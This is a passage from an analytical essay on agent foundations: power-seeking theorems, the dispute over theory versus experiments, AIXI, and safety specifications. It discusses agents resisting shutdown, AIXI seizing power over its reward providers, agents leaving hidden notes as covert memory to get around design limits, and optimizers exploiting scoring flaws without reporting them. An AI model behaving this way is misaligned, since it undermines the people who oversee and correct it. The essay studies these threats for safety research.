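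These explanations predict different things. If the counting argument explains why agents resist shutdown, agents with widely different goals should resist it, and more often when staying on gives them more states they could settle in. If agents resist because they are trying to finish a task, they should stop once it is done, however many options they have left. If resistance is a habit from training, it should appear in situations like those where developers rewarded it. We can't tell which explanation is right from reports that an agent resisted shutdown unless the tests varied the goals and options.

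Evidence on the other side has a similar weakness. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, since overtaken by newer models, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the picture of an AI system that can't understand what its users want, but like most coherence tests on language models, it tested only the answer to a hypothetical question.

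### Five questions about the power-seeking theorems

We can establish some of the premises without relying on the conclusion. In a small world, we can list the states an agent can reach and check that one region contains a copy of another without knowing what the agent wants. The result is also informative because, as the example of the student shows, a choice can give an agent more power without usually being best. It is harder to establish that an agent was as likely to get one arrangement of rewards as another. If our only evidence for this premise is that many trained agents avoid shutdown, we have already observed the conclusion and don't need the theorem.

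The result depends on that premise and its underlying description of states. For example, replacing one shutdown state with five harmless ones reduces the share of cases in which the machine stays on from two-thirds to two-sevenths. In the version for trained agents, the result also depends on the sign of the rewards.

Turner and Tadepalli varied the assumption that agents are optimal, Krakovna and Kramar varied the set of goals, and Tarsney varied the definition of power and the kind of decision problem. All of them assumed, in some form, that rearranged goals count equally. Thorstad and Turner himself each found that the power-seeking conclusion can weaken or disappear when the states or the plausible goals change. Nobody has yet derived how much each goal should count from a model of how training produces goals.

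The result weakens gradually when the world is slightly random or when training succeeds more often, but it can change abruptly when we describe the states differently, even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same.

For a video game, we can count the outcomes and check whether a training method is retargetable by changing the rewards and training again. For a language-model agent, there is no agreed list of states, and nobody knows how to sample the goals it might have learned. We can test the theorems' conclusion by checking whether the agent accepts shutdown in particular situations, but these tests don't show what it would do in situations as unfamiliar as the one in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem.

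## Whether theorems about agents need experiments

Theorems about coherence, markets, regulators, world models and power all have premises that are hard to check on a language-model agent. Some researchers in agent foundations think the field can make progress for now without trying to check them.

### The case for working without experiments

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes work that consists of reading mathematics books, thinking hard and trying to prove theorems. Altair, who worked with Harwood on how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment, finds it hard to imagine how an experiment would help, and compares being asked to run one to being asked to solder a prototype.

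Altair's main reason is that powerful agents do not exist yet, and building one to see what happens would be too dangerous. Altair thinks existing AI models are no substitute because they don't display the phenomenon in question. Altair also thinks the field has enough data. Chemists have to work out the underlying laws from how substances behave, but with AI systems we already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, and want to know what follows from them. Altair's model for this work is computability theory. Once people found the right definition of computation, they could prove a great deal about computers before anyone had built a general-purpose one.

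Experiments can still be necessary when the laws are known. In Hintikka's terms, the behaviour of a trained network may be part of the depth information in its code and training data, but nobody can extract it by reasoning alone. Training the network is often the only practical way to find out how it will behave. Mateusz Bagiński similarly suggested, in reply to Altair, that the study of agents may turn out to resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to simulate or observe much of the behaviour.

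Altair also mentions cosmologists, who can't rerun the origin of the universe, and nuclear physicists, who got the first reactions mostly right on the first attempt. But cosmologists have telescope observations, and the physicists who built the first reactor had measured how neutrons behaved in smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. Both fields had data, so these examples show only that a field can do without a full-scale trial.

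### The critics' reply

An anonymous commenter on Altair's post answered that researchers already have two kinds of agent to study, humans and AI models, and that the models are easy to test repeatedly. If a theory doesn't help us understand either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems, which will probably be messy too. The commenter added that how far a given system behaves like an agent is an empirical question.

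The commenter also thought that pure theory looks more reliable than it is because people remember the mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Another reader, aysja, replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that many central scientific ideas, including Einstein's about simultaneity, began as thought experiments. The commenter answered that such ideas lasted because scientists later tested them.

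Both points seem right. Thought alone can produce a good idea, but that doesn't show the idea is true of the world. A researcher who never tests an idea may also not notice when to stop working on it. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* describes "elegance traps", in which researchers whose programme began well keep extending it long after it has stopped producing new ideas or applications. The same essay criticises funders for distributing millions of dollars based on little more than the slogans "theory good" and "theory bad".

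Altair then clarified that "experiments" meant things like training a neural network, not all contact with reality. Altair worried constantly about whether assumptions matched the world, and intended to apply the theory once it made strong claims, which it did not yet do after more than three years of work. Altair said the goal was a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

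The dispute is then about when to test, and testing early has some advantages. Vafa and colleagues found that a network could predict orbits without having learned a usable law of gravity, which gave theorists a reason to distinguish world models that only predict well from those that also capture the underlying law. A theorist who learns this before choosing a definition can avoid years of work on the wrong one.

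Some theoretical ideas have already led to predictions. In the same discussion, the mathematician Cole Wyeth reported having predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences generated by random computer programs, without special training. They apparently are, though Wyeth called the connection to theory very loose.

### Whether powerful agents are still missing

Altair's premise is weaker in late 2026 than it was in 2025. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished research papers, along with six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and a machine to work on. The papers' original authors then assessed whether the results were publishable. Agents like these pursue a goal over many steps, use tools and decide how to spend limited resources,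 which is the kind of behaviour the theorems describe.

The theorems don't require an agent to be powerful, so it wouldn't be enough for Altair to reply that these agents are too weak to be the kind that matters. Coherence theorems are about preferences and offers, and world-model theorems are about success rates at certain goals. A theorem covers a weak agent that meets its premises, and if the agent meets them only approximately, we can measure how far the conclusion is from being true of it.

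Tests on today's agents cannot show whether a more capable agent will meet the same premises. This is a better argument for theory than the claim that there is nothing to test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded a non-profit, Sequent, partly for this reason. They think AI companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone confidence in a superintelligent system before it is trained. That confidence requires an argument that connects the systems we can test to the one we can't, and a theorem could be part of that argument.

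### Computability as a precedent

In 1936 Alan Turing defined computation using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Some details look arbitrary, such as whether the tape is endless in both directions or only to the right. But a machine with a one-way tape can imitate one with a two-way tape by using its odd-numbered squares for the right half and its even-numbered squares for the left. Similarly, a machine with two symbols can imitate one with eight by using three squares for each symbol.

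In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth calls this the best case of a robust definition. The lambda calculus has no tape and defines computation through rules for substituting one expression for another, yet it covers exactly the same functions as Turing's machines. Since such different ideas lead to the same set of functions, the set is unlikely to be an accident of notation. The agreement is also stronger than in most robustness analysis, because the proofs cover every computable function rather than a single result.

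Definitions in agent foundations have not converged like this. Two definitions of the same word often give different answers about the same system.

| Word | One definition | Another definition | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its behaviour maximizes some utility function | It would act differently if its actions had different effects | A rock |
| Goal | A ranking of final outcomes | A ranking of whole histories | A two-room machine that always switches |
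| Model | A rule that gives an action for each state | A rule whose actions reveal the state | A device that always does the same thing |
| Power | The number of outcomes still open | The average reward an agent could achieve | An impatient agent with two options now or three much later |

The closest thing to convergence in the theory of rational choice is that von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, derived expected utility from different axioms. But both sets of axioms include completeness, the assumption Thornley questioned, so the agreement between their results is not evidence for completeness.

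Altair's account of the history may also be wrong. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers, but wasn't confident about this. One reader, gjm, doubted it and thought that Turing's practical work on computers grew out of the theory. Another, dsj, recalled from a biography of Turing that he developed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics. David Hilbert had asked whether a mechanical method could decide which statements of logic are provable. If Turing did start from Hilbert's problem, he had a precise question, and his definition of computation was useful because it let him show that no such method exists. The question of which AI systems will be dangerous is not yet as precise as Hilbert's.

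Even a perfect definition of computation leaves some practical questions open. The anonymous commenter pointed out that an algorithm proven fast in theory may have enormous constants in its running time. For example, theorists classify an algorithm that takes 10³⁰ × n steps for a problem of size n as efficient, but a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need more than 30,000 years to run it even when n is 1.

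### AIXI as a limiting case

AIXI, developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the best-known attempt to define an ideal agent the way Turing defined computation. AIXI receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It considers every program that could be producing what it receives, discards the programs that don't match its experience so far, and weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares it to an idealized chess computer. No real computer could run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider.

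Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's experience. In the first, which is 10 bits long, button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, A gives nothing and B gives a reward of 3. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, or 80 per cent of the total. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so AIXI presses A. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language that reverses the two lengths, the expected reward is 0.2 for A and 2.4 for B, so AIXI presses B.

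If AIXI only had to predict, the choice of language would soon stop mattering. Translating programs from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. If the true program is 50 bits longer than a rival because of the language, and each observation is twice as likely under the true program, the true program catches up after 50 observations.

An agent that chooses its own actions may never make the observations that would correct its beliefs. Suppose AIXI's language makes AIXI almost certain that pressing B would end all rewards forever, while pressing A gives a small reward. Even if B is harmless, AIXI will keep pressing A and never find out. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The paper also examines Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy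 does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones, so this standard, like a utility function that fits any behaviour, can't be used to distinguish one agent from another.

Unlike any real agent, AIXI also stands outside its environment, so nothing in the world can alter how it computes. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn the usual criticisms of this assumption into theorems. They focus on a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Working out exactly where an idealization causes problems is a way to examine it without an experiment.

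### Modelling and implementation

Wyeth doubts that there is a single true theory of agents, but still uses AIXI. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth distinguishes two reasons to study an ideal agent. Some researchers hope to turn their theory into working code, while Wyeth wants a model of very intelligent systems that other people will build by other means. AIXI suits this purpose because it shows what happens as computing power grows without limit and its assumptions are explicit. One assumption is that the agent plans to get as much reward as it can, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses rewards to train behaviour that the system later carries out.

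Wyeth is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why a safety plan will fail, but not to conclude that one will succeed, because that requires knowing that the model stays accurate as systems become vastly more intelligent. The main example of a failure is an agent that takes control of its own reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review arguments that AIXI and similar learners would seek power over the people who provide their rewards, since this would let them secure the rewards themselves.

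The asymmetry is real but easy to overstate. AIXI's escape refutes the claim that a plan will control any reward-maximizing agent, however capable, just as Schelling's checkerboard refuted the claim that segregation requires prejudice. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the plan will control next year's system, because AIXI may have escaped by using computing power that next year's system will lack. A prediction that the plan will fail on a real system therefore also needs an argument that the system resembles the model in the relevant way.

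A reader of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, another post by Wyeth, raised an important objection: AIXI pursues whatever reward we specify, so the model leaves out the possibility that training produces a system with some other goal. Wyeth replied that AIXI has to learn where its rewards come from, and that a bad choice of language could leave it with a persistent false belief about this. From outside, that might look much like having a different goal. Wyeth accepts that results about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, at best.

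Wyeth has since moved further towards experiments. AIXI Labs, the non-profit Wyeth founded, studies versions of AIXI and aims to transfer the results to language-model agents. It lists several open questions about whether real agents come to resemble AIXI as they improve, including how limits on computation affect the preference for simple programs. According to a job advertisement, new recruits will help build its capacity for experiments "essentially from scratch".

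### How close a theorem is to the code

A reply to *Modeling versus Implementation* treats the distinction as a scale. At one end, researchers prove theorems about the exact code that a system runs. Further along, the theorems are about an algorithm that could run but would be too slow to compete, and the system's code closely resembles it. Further still, the algorithm only inspired the code. For example, Q-learning keeps a table of how good each action is in each state, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network, so proofs about Q-learning don't automatically apply to DQN. AIXI is at the far end of the scale.

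The reply goes on to separate three things that we should ask about any such result:

- How strong is the argument that the object in the theorem resembles the actual code?
- How strong is the evidence for the formal claim, which may be a full proof or a conjecture that people have failed to disprove?
- How well can we justify or test the assumptions, and do they leave out the hard part of the problem?

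A complete proof about AIXI is very strong evidence for the formal claim, but AIXI bears little resemblance to real code, and making the proof more rigorous would not change that. We might learn more about a real system from an unproved conjecture about an algorithm that closely resembles the system's code.

For safety, the reply recommends getting as close to the code as possible, though Wyeth thought it unrealistic to expect more than a loose resemblance. The reply suggests a way around this problem for systems that rely on a neural network nobody understands. A simpler program could accept only those of the network's suggestions that come with a proof of safety. A theorem about the simpler program would then apply whatever the network did.

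### Theorems as design specifications

Engineers can also use a theorem as a specification by building a system that satisfies its premises, even if no existing system does. For example, the bound on sorting covers every program that sorts by comparing items. An engineer can enforce this condition by hiding the items and telling the program only which of any two is larger. The bound then applies to anything that runs under this restriction, including a neural network.

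Dovetail, Altair's research group, hopes for something similar in AI. According to *How theory can help AI safety*, a mathematical description of a corrigible system, one that lets people correct it, would give engineers a strong reason to build systems that match it. Thornley's proposal for agents with gaps in their preferences is an early example. Dovetail expects theory to provide exact numbers less often than general guidance, such as a proof that some outcome becomes exponentially less likely as conditions change.

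Dovetail also hopes to show that some approaches are impractical, as chaos theory did for long-range weather forecasts. But the forecasting result needed measurements as well as theorems. If forecast errors doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would make forecasts useful for only about 20 days longer. Mathematics explains why the gain is so small, but we can learn the doubling time only from observation.

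Cohen and colleagues give a more detailed specification. They review why AIXI would seek power, then design a variant that should have no reason to. It maximizes only the rewards in the current session, during which it is in a sealed room with a human operator. Opening the door ends the session, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect those rewards. The proof that the agent will learn this also assumes, roughly, that false models in which outside events affect its rewards take more memory to run than an accurate model.

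Anyone who built this system would have to verify that the room was sealed, that the agent cared only about the current session, and that the assumption about memory was true. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, by Vanessa Kosoy, describes the main benefit of a proof as replacing a long series of doubtful steps with the question of whether the model's assumptions are true, though this doesn't give absolute confidence in a design. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a typical proof shows that anyone who could break a code could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. The proof doesn't show that the problem is hard, and it doesn't cover a device that reveals its secret key through its electricity use, because the model left electricity out.

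Premises about AI agents can fail in the same way. Suppose an engineer builds the two-room machine without memory, so that its action depends only on what it sees. If the machine can make a chalk mark on the floor, it can use the mark as memory. It could then switch rooms when it sees no mark and stay when it sees one, which the engineer thought was impossible. A language-model agent with no memory between sessions could leave itself notes in the files it works on. The engineer therefore has to check the machine's surroundings as well as its circuits, and check again if further training changes how it behaves.

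Developers may also not adopt a safe design if it performs much worse than ordinary deep learning. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth contrasts AIXI with Markov decision processes, a simpler framework in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Video games can meet this assumption exactly, and some of the resulting algorithms also work tolerably well in robotics, where the assumption is slightly false. Wyeth thinks the framework has probably been far more useful than AIXI, although it is less general. Wyeth suggests most projects in agent foundations should plan to turn theory into working systems, so that decision theory from five years ago would typically become a machine-learning paper today.

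### Where optimization breaks an approximate match

A real system will usually match its specification only approximately. Whether the match is close enough depends partly on how hard the system searches. In the discussion of *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth warns that strong optimization can break an abstraction that is slightly wrong.

Suppose a theorem assumes that an agent's scoring system rates plans correctly, and the system does so for 999 plans in 1,000. The remaining plan is harmful but scores higher than any good plan. The agent considers some plans at random and carries out the highest-scoring one.

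| Plans the agent considers | Chance that it carries out a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The scoring system is equally accurate in every row, but a more capable agent is more dangerous here because it is better at finding the exceptions. An approximation that looks harmless in an experiment on a weaker agent could therefore be disastrous with a stronger one.

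Another participant suggested that an agent that knew its goals were imperfect could use the same ability to find and correct the errors. They thought this would work if the agent began close enough to the right goals and improved them before doing serious harm. Wyeth did not think this immediately solved the problem. An agent that only wants a high score has no reason to report a plan that gets one by mistake.

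Engineers could try to make the premise exactly true, limit how many plans the agent considers, or search for the exceptions. Random checks are a poor way to search. Testers who examined 100 random plans would find nothing wrong about 90 per cent of the time, yet an agent that considered 10,000 would almost certainly choose a harmful one. Testers therefore have to search for high-scoring failures at least as thoroughly as the agent will.
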